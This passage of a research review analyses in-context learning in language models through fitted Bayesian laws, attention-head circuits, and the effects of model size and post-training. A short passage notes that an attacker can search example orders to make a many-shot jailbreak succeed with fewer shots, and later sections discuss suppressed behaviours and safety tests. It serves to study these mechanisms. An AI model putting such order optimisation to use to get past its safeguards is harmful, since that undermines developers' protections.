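Llama has a similar group, but its members are hard to find individually because ablating any one head raised the margin by at most 0.12 nats, while ablating 24 together raised it by 1.90. The origin of the brakes is unclear. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning Qwen on long prompts to strengthen them, since a recency bias hurts performance on those prompts, but 400 training steps did not change them.

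The balance between readers and brakes also depends on prompt length. In Qwen and SmolLM3, the order effect changes direction between six and twelve examples. No single γ can reproduce this change, because any value below 1 gives recent examples more weight at every length.

With twelve examples, the two groups roughly cancel on average, so reordering left Gao and Gao's mean margin unchanged even though it moved the margin on half of the individual prompts by more than a nat. This supports the usual defence of behavioural laws, that they describe averages. Bigelow and colleagues average over random sequences, so the effects of lucky and unlucky orders should largely offset each other in their results.

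The defence has limits even for order, because a developer worried about jailbreaks cares about the most effective prompt an attacker can find, and the attacker can try many orders. With the constants from the earlier worked example, where the prior is −4 and the evidence is the square root of N, an order that adds one nat moves the crossover from 16 shots to 9.

A stable average margin doesn't guarantee a stable average probability either, because a wider spread of margins pulls the average probability towards one half. If the spread changes with the number of examples, it will change the shape of the learning curve. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) suggests that it does. As prompts grew, accuracy varied less between example orders on tasks without reasoning, but more on reasoning tasks, whose examples include worked-out steps. An average over orders may therefore be a poorer guide to individual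 reasoning prompts as those prompts get longer.

### The repeat gate

Averaging over orders can't remove an effect that depends on which labels are in the prompt. The first four lines of the foo and bar prompt have the labels bar, foo, bar and foo. If we change these to bar, foo, vex and baz, the prompt still has four examples and the same sentences, but no label repeats. In Qwen, this change stops the lookup most of the time, and the model answers with one of the labels on only about 10% of such prompts.

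Repetition also helps explain why Gao and Gao's learning curve rises so steeply between one example per class and two. The effect depends on whether the prompt as a whole contains a repeat. The model can correctly retrieve a label that appears only once, as long as other labels repeat.

Gao and Gao traced this to a *gate*, a signal at the final arrow that controls whether the readers attend to the labels. Sixteen heads in layers 1–9 attend from each label to earlier copies of it and mark the repeats. Heads in layers 20–23 then attend evenly over the labels and collect those marks at the arrow, where they form a single direction in the residual stream. The activation along that direction is about +18 when labels repeat and −21 when they don't. Ablating the sixteen early heads lowers the +18 to about 0, so roughly half of the difference between the two cases must come from a source that Gao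 and Gao haven't identified.

The gate works through the attention sink, which scores high enough to take most of a reader's attention when no label repeats. Adding the gate direction by hand changes the reader's query, lowering the sink's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats in three strong readers. A drop of 3.65 nats makes the sink's softmax weight about 38 times smaller. The reader with that drop normally puts 0.91 of its attention on the sink when no label repeats. If its other scores stayed the same, the sink's share would fall to 0.21, the same as when labels do repeat.

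A direct test gave a somewhat smaller change. With the sixteen early heads ablated, adding the gate direction to prompts without repeats lowered this reader's attention to the sink from 0.91 to 0.37 and raised the margin by 0.58 nats. Only a quarter to a third of the effect on the margin passed through the queries of the twenty main readers, so the sink mechanism explains part of the gate's effect on the answer but not all of it.

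The gate is also much weaker in Llama, which still gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeats. In both Llama and SmolLM3, ablating the early heads moved the gate signal in the expected direction but didn't cleanly turn off the lookup, apparently because those heads carry other information.

Averaging over example orders doesn't solve this problem for a behavioural law, because a prompt with the labels bar, foo, vex and baz has no repeated label in any order. The persona experiments couldn't have revealed the problem, because their answers are all yes or no, so any prompt with three or more examples must repeat an answer. If the same gate operates there, it could affect only the first few points of the curve.

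### Could a richer likelihood include the gate?

A Bayesian learner can have something like a gate if it is unsure whether the prompt contains a mapping at all. Suppose it considers two hypotheses. Under "mapping", an example repeats the label its class had before with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets a random word. Under "no mapping", every label is a random choice from 1,000 words. The first label for a class is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it provides no evidence. A repeat is 800 times as likely under "mapping", which adds 6.7 nats, while a new label for an old class subtracts 1.6. With prior log-odds of −6 on "mapping", the beliefs are:

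| Prompt | Log-odds of a mapping | Belief in a mapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two classes, one example each | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| Three examples, one label repeated | +0.7 | 66% |
| Four examples, both labels repeated | +7.4 | 99.9% |
| Four examples from two classes, four labels | −9.2 | 0.01% |

This learner hardly uses the labels until one repeats. It also reproduces the more surprising finding that a single example is enough to learn a class's label, once repeats in other classes have made it highly probable that there is a mapping.

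Gao and Gao's training experiments support the same conclusion. They trained small transformers from scratch on prompts with and without repeated labels. When copying the matching label was always the right answer, no gate formed, and the margin was about the same with or without repeats. They then made the answers to prompts without repeats unpredictable in the training data, so copying was useless on those prompts. Four of five models learned this task, and all four developed a gate. Their margins were about 9 nats on prompts with repeats and 2 nats on prompts without. The gate therefore seems to reflect what repetition predicted in the training data, as a learned likelihood should.

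So a richer likelihood can probably account for the gate, but the resulting law needs more than N as an input. A simple version would use the number of repeats, which is N minus the number of different labels. A twelve-shot prompt has ten repeats if it uses two labels, but only six repeats if it uses six labels. For a fixed set of labels, this correction only shifts the curve sideways, so a law fitted to N could include the shift in its constants. Those constants would then be wrong for prompts with a different number of labels.

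One experiment could distinguish the Bayesian version from a plain repeat detector. The prompt would use foo and bar several times each, but assign them to complaints and compliments at random. A Bayesian learner should largely ignore the labels because they don't depend on the class. The sixteen early heads match only identical labels, so they would still mark the repeats, though the unexplained half of the gate signal might depend on the classes.

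### One wrong example

A prompt can also contain examples that contradict each other. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four Qwen and Llama models two tasks that they could do only with examples. The models had to work out which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stood for and, in the second task, what invented words meant. The researchers then corrupted a single example, for instance by giving the product of two numbers where the other examples gave the sum.

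Corrupting one example in the prompt lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58 on the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when the prompt had eight examples, seven of them correct, and the size of the drop depended on the wrong example's position. When the corruption made a correct arithmetic answer wrong, the new answer matched the corrupted operation 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama 3.2 3B.

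Under Bigelow and colleagues' untested rule for mixed labels, seven correct examples and one wrong one should have the same effect as six correct examples. If a model does nearly as well with six correct examples as with eight, the rule predicts almost no loss. A model that followed each operation in proportion to its frequency would do worse, using the wrong one about one time in eight, but its errors wouldn't depend on the wrong example's position. Neither the rule nor proportional following can explain a loss of 58 points.

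Gao and Gao's sentence swap corrupts the prompt in a similar way, because it leaves one label on a sentence of the wrong class. The swap lowered the margin far more in Qwen than in SmolLM3 or Llama, so a single weight for contrary examples is unlikely to work across models, although the sets of prompts also differed.

Jiao and colleagues found traces of both the correct and the corrupted operation inside the models. Using probes, they could detect both in the early and middle layers, while a preference for one in the output formed only near the last layer. When they prompted for the operation itself and decoded the last layer, the correct operation had a probability of 0.53 without corruption. With one wrong example, its probability fell to 0.39, and that of the corrupted operation rose from zero to 0.22.

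They then looked for the heads responsible at each stage. *Vulnerability heads*, mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to particular positions and change their output a lot when the example there is wrong. *Susceptible heads*, mostly in late layers, lose much of their preference for the correct operation when one example is corrupted. In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared half of the top 20 susceptible heads but only four of the top 20 vulnerability heads, so the late stage seems to be more general.

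Gao and Gao suggest that their brake heads determine which of two conflicting recent labels prevails. If so, the brake heads would be related to the susceptible heads, but neither paper compares the two groups.

Ablating the heads that Jiao and colleagues identified improved accuracy, though usually not by much. The largest relative gains were 11% in Llama 3.2 3B, from ablating eight vulnerability heads, and 10% in Qwen3-0.6B, from ablating five susceptible heads. The best gains were under 5% in Llama 3.1 8B and under 2% in Qwen3-4B. Random ablations lowered accuracy, so the identified heads do contribute to the errors, but in the larger models most of the damage from one wrong example must come from somewhere else.

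## What model size and post-training change: prior, evidence or gain

Developers can make a model larger or *post-train* it, which means training it further after pretraining so that it follows instructions and avoids unwanted behaviour. Either change can shift the model's learning curve. In the log-odds, the shift could come from a change in the prior, in the evidence from each example, or in a *gain* that multiplies both by the same factor. Arora and colleagues attribute the effect of light post-training mainly to the prior, while Gao and Gao found something closer to a gain.

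### How each change moves the crossover

Without steering, Bigelow and colleagues' equation gives the log-odds of the demonstrated answer as ℓ(N) = b + γN^(1−α), where b is the prior and γN^(1−α) is the evidence. Adding Δ to the prior moves the crossover point because it replaces b with b + Δ in the crossover formula, just as steering replaced b with b + am.

Multiplying the whole log-odds by a gain g leaves it in place, because g cancels:

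$$g\,b + g\,\gamma N^{1-\alpha} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; N^* = \left[-\frac{g\,b}{g\,\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)} = \left[-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The table applies each change to the earlier worked example, with b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5.

| Shots | Original | Prior lowered by 1 nat | Evidence halved | Gain of 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.8% | under 0.01% |
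| 4 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 16 | 50% | 26.9% | 11.9% | 50% |
| 25 | 73.1% | 50% | 18.2% | 92.4% |
| 64 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 50% | over 99.9% |

A gain makes the model less likely to comply before the crossover and more likely to comply after it. This matters for safety tests that use short prompts, because with no examples the gain of 2.5 lowers the log-odds from −4 to −10, exactly as a prior shift of 6 nats would. The prior shift would also delay the crossover from 16 shots to 100, while the gain would not move it.

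In Arora and colleagues' scaling law, a gain would appear as both a more extreme prior and more evidence per shot. A lower fitted prior could therefore come from a gain or from a change in the prior alone, and the other constants are needed to tell which.

### Fine-tuning on artificial tasks

Arora and colleagues took their GINC models, which had learned five equally common tasks, and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train them further on text from only one. They varied the amount of text from 1% to 100% of five passes through the pretraining data and refitted the law after training on each amount.

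The fitted prior shifted abruptly to the favoured task once fine-tuning passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. Further training also lowered the model's probabilities for correct answers on the other four tasks. Light fine-tuning therefore mostly changed the prior, but heavy fine-tuning also damaged the model's knowledge of each task.

The effect of size depends on how the models are trained. When Arora and colleagues gave every size the same number of pretraining steps, the small models were undertrained. Fine-tuning changed their per-example probabilities much faster than those of the large models, so it looked more superficial in the large models. Most of this difference disappeared when every size was trained with about the same amount of computation.

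They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred text came from the favoured task and the rejected text from one of the others. DPO lowered the per-example probabilities of all five tasks, including the favoured one. This can happen because DPO rewards a larger ratio between the probabilities of the two continuations. If the preferred one's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while the rejected one's falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the ratio rises from 2.5 to 20.

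Every law fitted the data worse as post-training continued. Averaged over the five model sizes, the Bayesian law's error rose from 0.034 at the smallest listed amount of SFT to 0.111 at the largest, and from 0.054 to 0.119 with DPO. The rival laws had almost the same errors. Part of the increase may come from the error measure, which divides by the mean probability, because suppressing four tasks lowers that mean. But the fitted constants are still less trustworthy after heavy post-training.

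### Base and instruct versions of Llama

The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had lower fitted priors on suppressed behaviours than the base model, but its belief in them reached a similar level with enough examples. Arora and colleagues take this as further evidence that instruction tuning changes only the prior over tasks.

Their other constants changed too. On true-or-false factual claims, the efficiency coefficient K fell from 0.40 in the base model to 0.22 in the instruct model, while the ceiling P⁺ rose from 0.53 to 0.89. K also fell and P⁺ also rose on the personality questions.

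Each shot contributes K ln(P⁺/P⁻) of evidence, so the evidence per shot can rise even when K falls. Suppose the alternative task gives the demonstrated answer probability P⁻ = 1 − P⁺, which is 0.47 in the base model and 0.11 in the instruct model. The evidence per shot would then rise from 0.04 to 0.46 nats, even though K nearly halved. The fits do show a lower prior, but that isn't the only change, and they don't exclude a gain.

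### Following the examples or the meaning of the labels

Gao and Gao separated the two influences by using labels that mean something. In one of their tasks, twelve sentences about animals or food carry the labels "animal" and "food". A second version of each prompt exchanges the two words throughout, so that sentences about animals carry the label "food". In both versions, the correct answer is the one that follows the examples. Word meaning supports that answer in the natural version and opposes it in the swapped one, so they write the two margins as

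$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P \qquad M_{\text{swapped}} = R - P$$

R is half the sum of the margins and is the part that follows the demonstrations. P is half their difference and is the part that follows word meaning. For a swapped prompt, −P corresponds to the prior log-odds and R to the evidence.

They measured both parts in four Qwen3 base models:

| Parameters | R (nats) | P (nats) | P/R | Swapped margin |
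| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 | +1.05 |

From the smallest model to the largest, P grew 2.6-fold and R grew 3.6-fold. This is equivalent to a gain of 2.6 on both terms and a further increase of about 40% in the evidence term, R. In the smallest model, P and R cancel. In the largest, if the two labels shared all the probability, the swapped margin would give the demonstrated label 74%.

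The split is only arithmetic, so P also includes any other difference between the two versions. Suppose word meaning contributes 2 nats, and the examples contribute 4 nats with natural labels but 2 with swapped ones. The margins would be 6 and 0, so R and P would both be 3, and P would overstate the effect of meaning by half. R also depends on the labels. In the 4-billion-parameter model, R is 2.87 nats, while the whole margin with arbitrary labels is only about 1.6. Gao and Gao found that more heads are involved in copying when the labels are familiar words.

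There is some evidence that the two parts have different sources inside the model. Removing most of the MLPs worsened predictions by 3.8 nats with natural labels but only 1.1 nats with symbols, so much of P seems to come from outside the label-lookup circuit.

### Why larger models follow swapped labels

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) had already reported this behaviour in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They gave models from several families 16 examples per class and swapped a growing share of the labels. They scored answers against the original labels, so accuracy below 50% meant a model was following the swapped ones. With every label swapped, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% in text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, while small models stayed near or above chance. They described the ability to override word meaning as emerging with scale.

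The Qwen measurements suggest a less abrupt change. Answers flip when R exceeds P, so a gradual shift in the balance between them can produce a sudden change in accuracy. Gao and Gao found reader heads, brake heads and a working gate in all four models, so the change didn't require a new component in the larger ones. Size alone doesn't determine the balance. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, reached chance but went no further, and the Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters also reached chance.

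Gao and Gao attribute part of the change to heads that suppress the influence of word meaning. Removing these heads one at a time raised P by a total of 1.7 nats in the smallest model and 4.0 in the largest. This total rose with each increase in model size, as did the swapped margin. But the readers' total effect and R also rose with each increase, so we can't tell from only four models which of them drives the change.

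All these measurements used twelve examples, so the crossover point can only be estimated roughly. If P stays constant and R grows with the square root of the number of examples, the crossover is at 12 × (P/R)² examples, where R is the value measured at twelve. This falls from about 13 examples in the smallest model to about 6 in the largest.

Some models may have no crossover. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models learned swapped labels only partly, even when the examples filled the available context. They learned natural labels fastest, then arbitrary labels, then swapped ones, as one would expect if word meaning acts as a prior. But evidence that keeps growing should eventually overcome any fixed prior, so the partial learning suggests that R can level off below P. This could happen if reader heads have a fixed amount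 of attention to divide among the examples.

### Post-training as a gain

Gao and Gao repeated the measurement on the instruct version of the 4-billion-parameter model. They had predicted that post-training would raise P and leave R unchanged, which is what a change of prior would do. Instead, both rose by similar factors:

| Qwen3-4B | R (nats) | P (nats) | P/R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
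| Instruct | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.92 |

R grew 2.5-fold and P grew 2.7-fold. Under the same square-root assumption, the estimated crossover moves only from 9 shots to 10. Keeping only the 189 heads that Gao and Gao had identified in the base model preserved 79% of R in the instruct model, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

Research on *calibration* independently supports this. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% probability are right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model was badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Dividing the model's logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. When there are two possible answers, this also divides the log-odds by 2.5, so the training had acted roughly like a gain of 2.5. The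 match with Gao and Gao's figure is probably a coincidence, since the models and tasks were different.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were still significantly worse calibrated than their base versions, in every chat format tested. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured the distance between models' answers and a requested distribution. In the OLMo-2 family, this distance grew at every stage of post-training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 after the last stage. A gain would increase the distance, since a gain of 2.5 turns a 70–30 split into 89–11, but other distortions would too.

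### Why a single gain isn't enough

A gain that applied to everything should also have raised the margin with arbitrary labels, but that margin apparently didn't rise. When the output of every head at the final arrow was replaced on Gao and Gao's arbitrary-label prompts, the base model lost 0.69 nats with symbols and 0.95 with rare words, and the instruct model lost 0.60 and 1.00. If post-training had multiplied the whole lookup by 2.5, these losses should have grown by about that factor. The gain may therefore apply only to familiar words. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) also found that instruction tuning differs from simply rescaling the logits. The effect of tuning on the spread of a model's probabilities varied with model size, and this variation differed across model families.

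Accuracy provides another test, because a pure gain would leave it unchanged at every shot count. Multiplying the log-odds between two answers by a positive constant never changes which one is more likely. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested both versions of Llama 3.1 8B with swapped labels on two sets of reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The table gives accuracy against the original labels.

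| Shots | SST-2, base | SST-2, instruct | IMDB, base | IMDB, instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78.5% | 86.6% | 75.0% | 89.8% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 76.4% | 89.0% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 66.4% | 68.6% | 73.7% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 37.4% | 47.4% | 41.1% | 48.4% |

The base and instruct models both fall below 50% between four and eight examples. Linear interpolation between those two measurements puts the crossover at 6.3 and 6.9 examples for the base model and at 7.5 and 7.7 for the instruct model. Post-training therefore delayed the crossover slightly, which a change in gain alone can't do.

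The difference was larger for hate-speech detection. With eight swapped examples, the base model's accuracy was 34.6% and the instruct model's was 53.7%. But the base model scored only 40.5% with no examples, so the examples had little correct prior knowledge to override.

Krishna Kumar's accuracy figures show that Llama followed the swapped labels on more than half of the reviews after eight examples. Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that models of this size cannot follow swapped labels, because their "semantic override rate" was zero. That rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, and no answer can match both.

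Wei and colleagues found a stronger shift when they compared PaLM, a Google model, with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. With all labels swapped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. Flan-PaLM was also better at learning arbitrary labels, by 9.6 percentage points in the smallest model. Instruction tuning strengthened the influence of both word meaning and the examples, with a larger effect on word meaning.

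In all three model families, post-training increased the influence of word meaning relative to the examples, by very little in Qwen and by a lot in PaLM. This is probably best described as a gain on familiar labels combined with a prior shift that depends on the model and the training. Other kinds of training can favour the evidence instead. After Gao and Gao fine-tuned Qwen on prompts full of labelled examples, removing the reader heads reduced performance roughly three times as much as before.

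### An experiment to separate the explanations

Arora and colleagues' results don't outright contradict Gao and Gao's. Arora and colleagues studied artificial tasks and behaviours that post-training is meant to suppress, while Gao and Gao studied the ordinary meanings of words, which developers have no reason to suppress. They also used different models. Post-training could raise the gain on many answers and also lower the prior on a few targeted behaviours.

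To separate these effects, a researcher could give the base and instruct versions of one model the same prompts, from zero shots to well past the crossover. Let ℓ be the base model's log-odds at some shot count and ℓ′ the instruct model's. Plotting ℓ′ against ℓ would give a different line for each kind of change:

| What post-training changes | Predicted line | How to recognize it |
| --- | --- | --- |
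| Prior, by Δ | ℓ′ = ℓ + Δ | Slope of 1 |
| Evidence, by a factor g | ℓ′ = gℓ + (1 − g)b | No change at zero shots |
| Gain, by a factor g | ℓ′ = gℓ | No change at the crossover |

These predictions don't depend on how evidence grows with the number of shots, so the test doesn't require choosing between the rival laws. If post-training changes how quickly returns diminish, the points will form a curve instead of a straight line. The researcher should average log-odds over prompts, since averaging probabilities would distort the slope.

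Testing one behaviour wouldn't be enough, because separate changes to the prior and the evidence could by chance have the same effect as a gain. The experiment should therefore include suppressed behaviours, swapped word labels and arbitrary labels. Under a general gain, the slope should be the same for all of them, while targeted suppression should shift only the suppressed behaviours downward.

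The zero-shot prompts would also test Gao and Gao's split. Without examples, R contributes nothing, so the margin in favour of the natural label should equal P. If the margin differs from the P measured at twelve shots, the examples have changed the influence of word meaning, and P is not a fixed prior.

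## Whether a circuit can carry out a Bayesian update

A fitted equation and a list of attention heads may be compatible explanations of the same learning curve, describing one process at different levels. The vision scientist David Marr argued in 1982 that any information-processing system has three levels of description. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its procedure and how it represents data, and the implementation level covers its physical parts. A pocket calculator and a person with a pencil both add, so they match at the computational level. They differ at the algorithmic level because the calculator works in binary and the person in decimal digits, and at the implementation level because they use different physical parts.

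Saying that a language model updates its belief in the demonstrated task by Bayes' rule describes what the model computes. The procedure for doing so could be to average one vector per example and then decode the average, with the attention heads and MLPs as the parts that carry it out. Bigelow and colleagues cite Marr when they argue that Bayesian ideas can explain both a model's behaviour and its internal representations.

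Descriptions at different levels can all be true of one model, but they must be consistent with each other. For example, a procedure that doesn't track how many examples it has processed can't add up their evidence. The behavioural laws already contain constants for departures from Bayes' rule (K in Arora and colleagues' law and α in the belief equation). If the behavioural and circuit accounts describe the same process, the procedure or the circuit's parts should explain the values of those constants.

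Joining the accounts could mean any of three things:

1. A circuit computes the posterior, the updated belief that Bayes' rule gives.
2. Measurements of a circuit supply the constants of a behavioural law, so that nobody has to fit them to a learning curve.
3. Bayesian reasoning predicts which circuit a model will develop during training.

### Four circuits for four Bayesian predictors

Researchers can check whether a circuit computes the posterior only when they know the correct posterior. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. They drew a fixed set of chains before training and varied the size of the set.

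A network can handle such a sequence in two ways. It can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, or it can recognize which training chain produced the sequence and use the table stored in its weights. Either way, it can rely on counts of single states or on counts of neighbouring pairs. Each of the four combinations has an exact Bayesian predictor:

| Predictor | Evidence it uses | Source of its prediction |
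| --- | --- | --- |
| 1-Gen | Counts of single states | Those counts |
| 2-Gen | Counts of neighbouring pairs | What has followed the current state so far |
| 1-Mem | Counts of single states | Stored tables, weighted by their posterior |
| 2-Mem | Counts of neighbouring pairs | Stored tables, weighted by their posterior |

During training, the networks' outputs came close to one predictor after another. Gibson and colleagues traced a circuit for each by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average. The 2-Gen circuit is an induction head that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed them.

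In the 2-Mem circuit, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states. The second attention layer averages these encodings over the whole sequence, and the last MLP combines the average with the current state to make the prediction. The average works as a task vector. When the researchers moved it from one chain's sequence into another's, the network predicted from the first chain's table. Linear decoders also suggested that the vector encodes the posterior over chains rather than the pair counts. This is strong evidence that a circuit can compute a posterior, at least in a network this small.

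The circuit also determines how quickly predictions improve with context. The 2-Gen predictor estimates the probability that state τ follows the current state μ as

$$\hat p(\tau\mid\mu) = \frac{m_{\tau\mu}+1}{n_\mu+10}$$

where n_μ is the number of earlier visits to μ and m_τμ is the number of those that led to τ. Suppose the true probability is 30%. After 100 observations the sequence has visited μ about ten times, three of them followed by τ, so the estimate is 4/20, or 20%. After 1,000 observations it is 31/110, or 28%.

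Recognizing a chain takes less data because the predictor only has to tell the stored tables apart. With 128 chains, the ideal 2-Mem predictor came close to its best performance after about 100 observations, while 1-Mem took about 1,000. The 2-Gen predictor became comparable to 2-Mem only after about 10,000 observations. These figures are for the ideal predictors, not the trained networks.

The two strategies also produce curves of different shapes. A learner that chooses among a finite list of tasks closes in on the right one exponentially. A learner that estimates unknown probabilities has an excess loss that falls roughly as 1/n, a power law. Both learners follow Bayes' rule and differ only in their priors. A slow approach to the ceiling in long prompts therefore counts against Arora and colleagues' finite list of tasks, but not against Bayesian inference in general, because the model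 may be estimating the probabilities of a new task instead of recognizing a familiar one.

### How close small transformers come to the exact posterior

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) directly measured how far transformers' predictions were from those of the Bayesian posterior. In one task, transformers with about 2.7 million parameters were given pairs from a random one-to-one matching of 20 symbols and predicted the partner of a new symbol. The correct prediction gives each unused partner equal probability. In another task, each prompt began with the probabilities that define a new five-state hidden Markov model, and the transformer had to update its predictions after every observation.

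Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured the error in entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a prediction. The average error was 0.003 bits on the matching task. On the hidden Markov task, it was 0.000075 bits over 20 observations, the length used in training. An MLP of the same size was off by about 0.4 bits on that task. Two predictions can have the same entropy and still differ, so they also compared the full distributions, which agreed closely.

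| Hidden Markov task | 20 observations | 30 observations | 50 observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full transformer | 0.000075 bits | 0.0125 bits | 0.029 bits |
| No attention in the top two layers | 0.0016 bits | 0.56 bits | 1.79 bits |

The researchers seem to go too far in taking the smooth growth of the full transformer's error as strong evidence that it learned an update rule that works at any position. The error at 50 observations is nearly 400 times the error at 20. Because later observations can't affect earlier predictions, the average error over observations 21 to 50 must be about 0.048 bits. That is still small next to the 2.3 bits of uncertainty in a uniform guess among five symbols, so the model still tracks the hidden state, but no longer almost exactly.

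The second row of the table shows that extrapolating a learning curve can be misleading. Both transformers look nearly perfect at the training length, but only one remains usable beyond it. Small differences in setup also affect the error. Another transformer of almost the same size, which the researchers trained to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits on this task.

The requirements of both tasks differ somewhat from those of a persona prompt. In the matching task, each pair rules out possibilities completely, so there is no partial evidence to weigh. In the hidden Markov task, the hidden state keeps changing, so old observations lose their relevance. A persona stays the same throughout the prompt, and under Bayes' rule each matching answer should add to the accumulated evidence for it.

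### How an average can become a total

Keeping a total is awkward for attention heads, which can only average. If two examples and twenty examples carry the same average evidence, their averages look alike, but the twenty should produce a much stronger belief. The 2-Mem circuit has this problem too. Its task vector is

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$$

where λ is the encoding of one pair. The exact posterior depends on n as well as on the average, so the last MLP needs some other sign of how long the sequence is. A distinctive first token could provide one, since its share of an even average is 1/n.

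Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, found a different solution in networks with about 4,000 parameters. Their data consist of shuffled groups of three symbols, standing for a cause and its two effects. The cause and effects are each plus or minus, and each effect matches the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the set of symbols. At 0.8, one plus effect gives log-odds of 1.39 that the cause is plus (a probability of 80%), and two plus effects give 2.77 (94%).

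Just after the attention layer, one direction in the residual stream represents the belief about the cause. Two effects that disagree cancel along this direction, as they should. But two that agree move the residual stream no further along it than one does, so at this point the signal reflects the sign of the evidence but not its amount.

The amount comes from the normalization before the output, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Part of the stream records which of the three variables have appeared. The vectors for the three variables sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half the third. This part of the stream therefore shrinks when a second variable appears, which reduces the overall size and makes the belief signal larger after the division.

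For one set of symbols, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the networks to predict the cause after both effects. The networks still gave about the right log-odds after one effect, but after two effects the log-odds fell short of the correct doubling. The residual stream shrank only 67% as much for these symbols as for the others.

The researchers also pushed the activations along the belief direction. After one effect, the push changed the predictions for both the cause and the remaining effect, and kept them in the relation that Bayes' rule requires. A push towards one particular answer would not do that. After two effects, the same push changed the log-odds of the cause more, as the normalization explanation predicts.

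So averaging doesn't prevent counting, although these networks only had to count to two. Whether normalization could do the same for a hundred examples is unknown, but a simple calculation suggests a limit. Let s be the size of the task signal that all the examples share and c the size of everything else in the residual stream that doesn't depend on them. Suppose the quirks of individual examples have size v and average out as N grows. After normalization, the task signal is proportional to

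$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+c^2+v^2/N}}$$

This rises with N but levels off once the quirks have averaged out. It would fit Li and colleagues' finding that task vectors in Gemma 3 tend to get shorter as examples accumulate, but it is a guess based on a tiny network.

### Attention weights as probabilities

Attention weights can also be treated as a Bayesian posterior. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works out when this is exact. Suppose a head's query is a copy of the key at one unknown earlier position plus normally distributed noise of a certain size. If the prior over positions depends on the lengths of the keys in the right way, each position's attention weight equals its posterior probability.

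This is a belief about where to look, whereas the behavioural laws concern a belief about the task. For a reader head, the factor e^L in the read law would be the ratio by which the head favours a matching label's position over a non-matching one. That ratio does not represent confidence that the prompt follows any rule.

The result also isn't evidence that a model has learned Bayesian inference. A suitable prior exists for any finite set of keys, so the identity holds even in a transformer with random weights. It is informative only if a researcher can show independently that the keys and values represent what the theory requires.

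Chedid also points out that Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of the hypotheses, but a transformer averages vectors first and makes a prediction from the result. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses give the answer "bar" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The Bayesian prediction is 0.6. If the averaged vectors represent log-odds, the model averages 2.20 and −0.85 and gets 0.68, which is a probability of 0.66. The two procedures agree once one hypothesis dominates, so the difference matters most around the crossover.

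An average can still contain all the information needed to compute a posterior. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) treat each layer as measuring the hidden task by averaging some quantity over the examples. Later layers can use the earlier results to choose what to measure next. For a linear regression task with a normally distributed prior, they prove that choosing measurements this way brings no benefit, because the remaining uncertainty depends on which quantities are measured and not on their values. One wide layer therefore does as well as several narrow ones. With a tree-shaped prior, several layers do better because the early results show which branch to examine next.

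Experiments on trained transformers with linear attention, which drops the softmax, agreed with the theory. The theory may help explain why Gemma-2 passes information between examples before collecting it at the end of the prompt. If the early exchange establishes that the answers are cities, later heads can look for the relation between each city and its country. But the regression analysis assumes an unlimited number of examples, so it doesn't give a learning curve.

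### Which circuit does training produce?

The Bayesian account may also explain why a model has one circuit and not another. To predict when small transformers memorize their training tasks and when they generalize to new ones, Wurgaft and colleagues treated training as a process that gathers evidence about which strategy is better. With T for the number of training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorizing are

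$$\eta = \gamma\,T^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\left(C_M^{\beta}-C_G^{\beta}\right)$$

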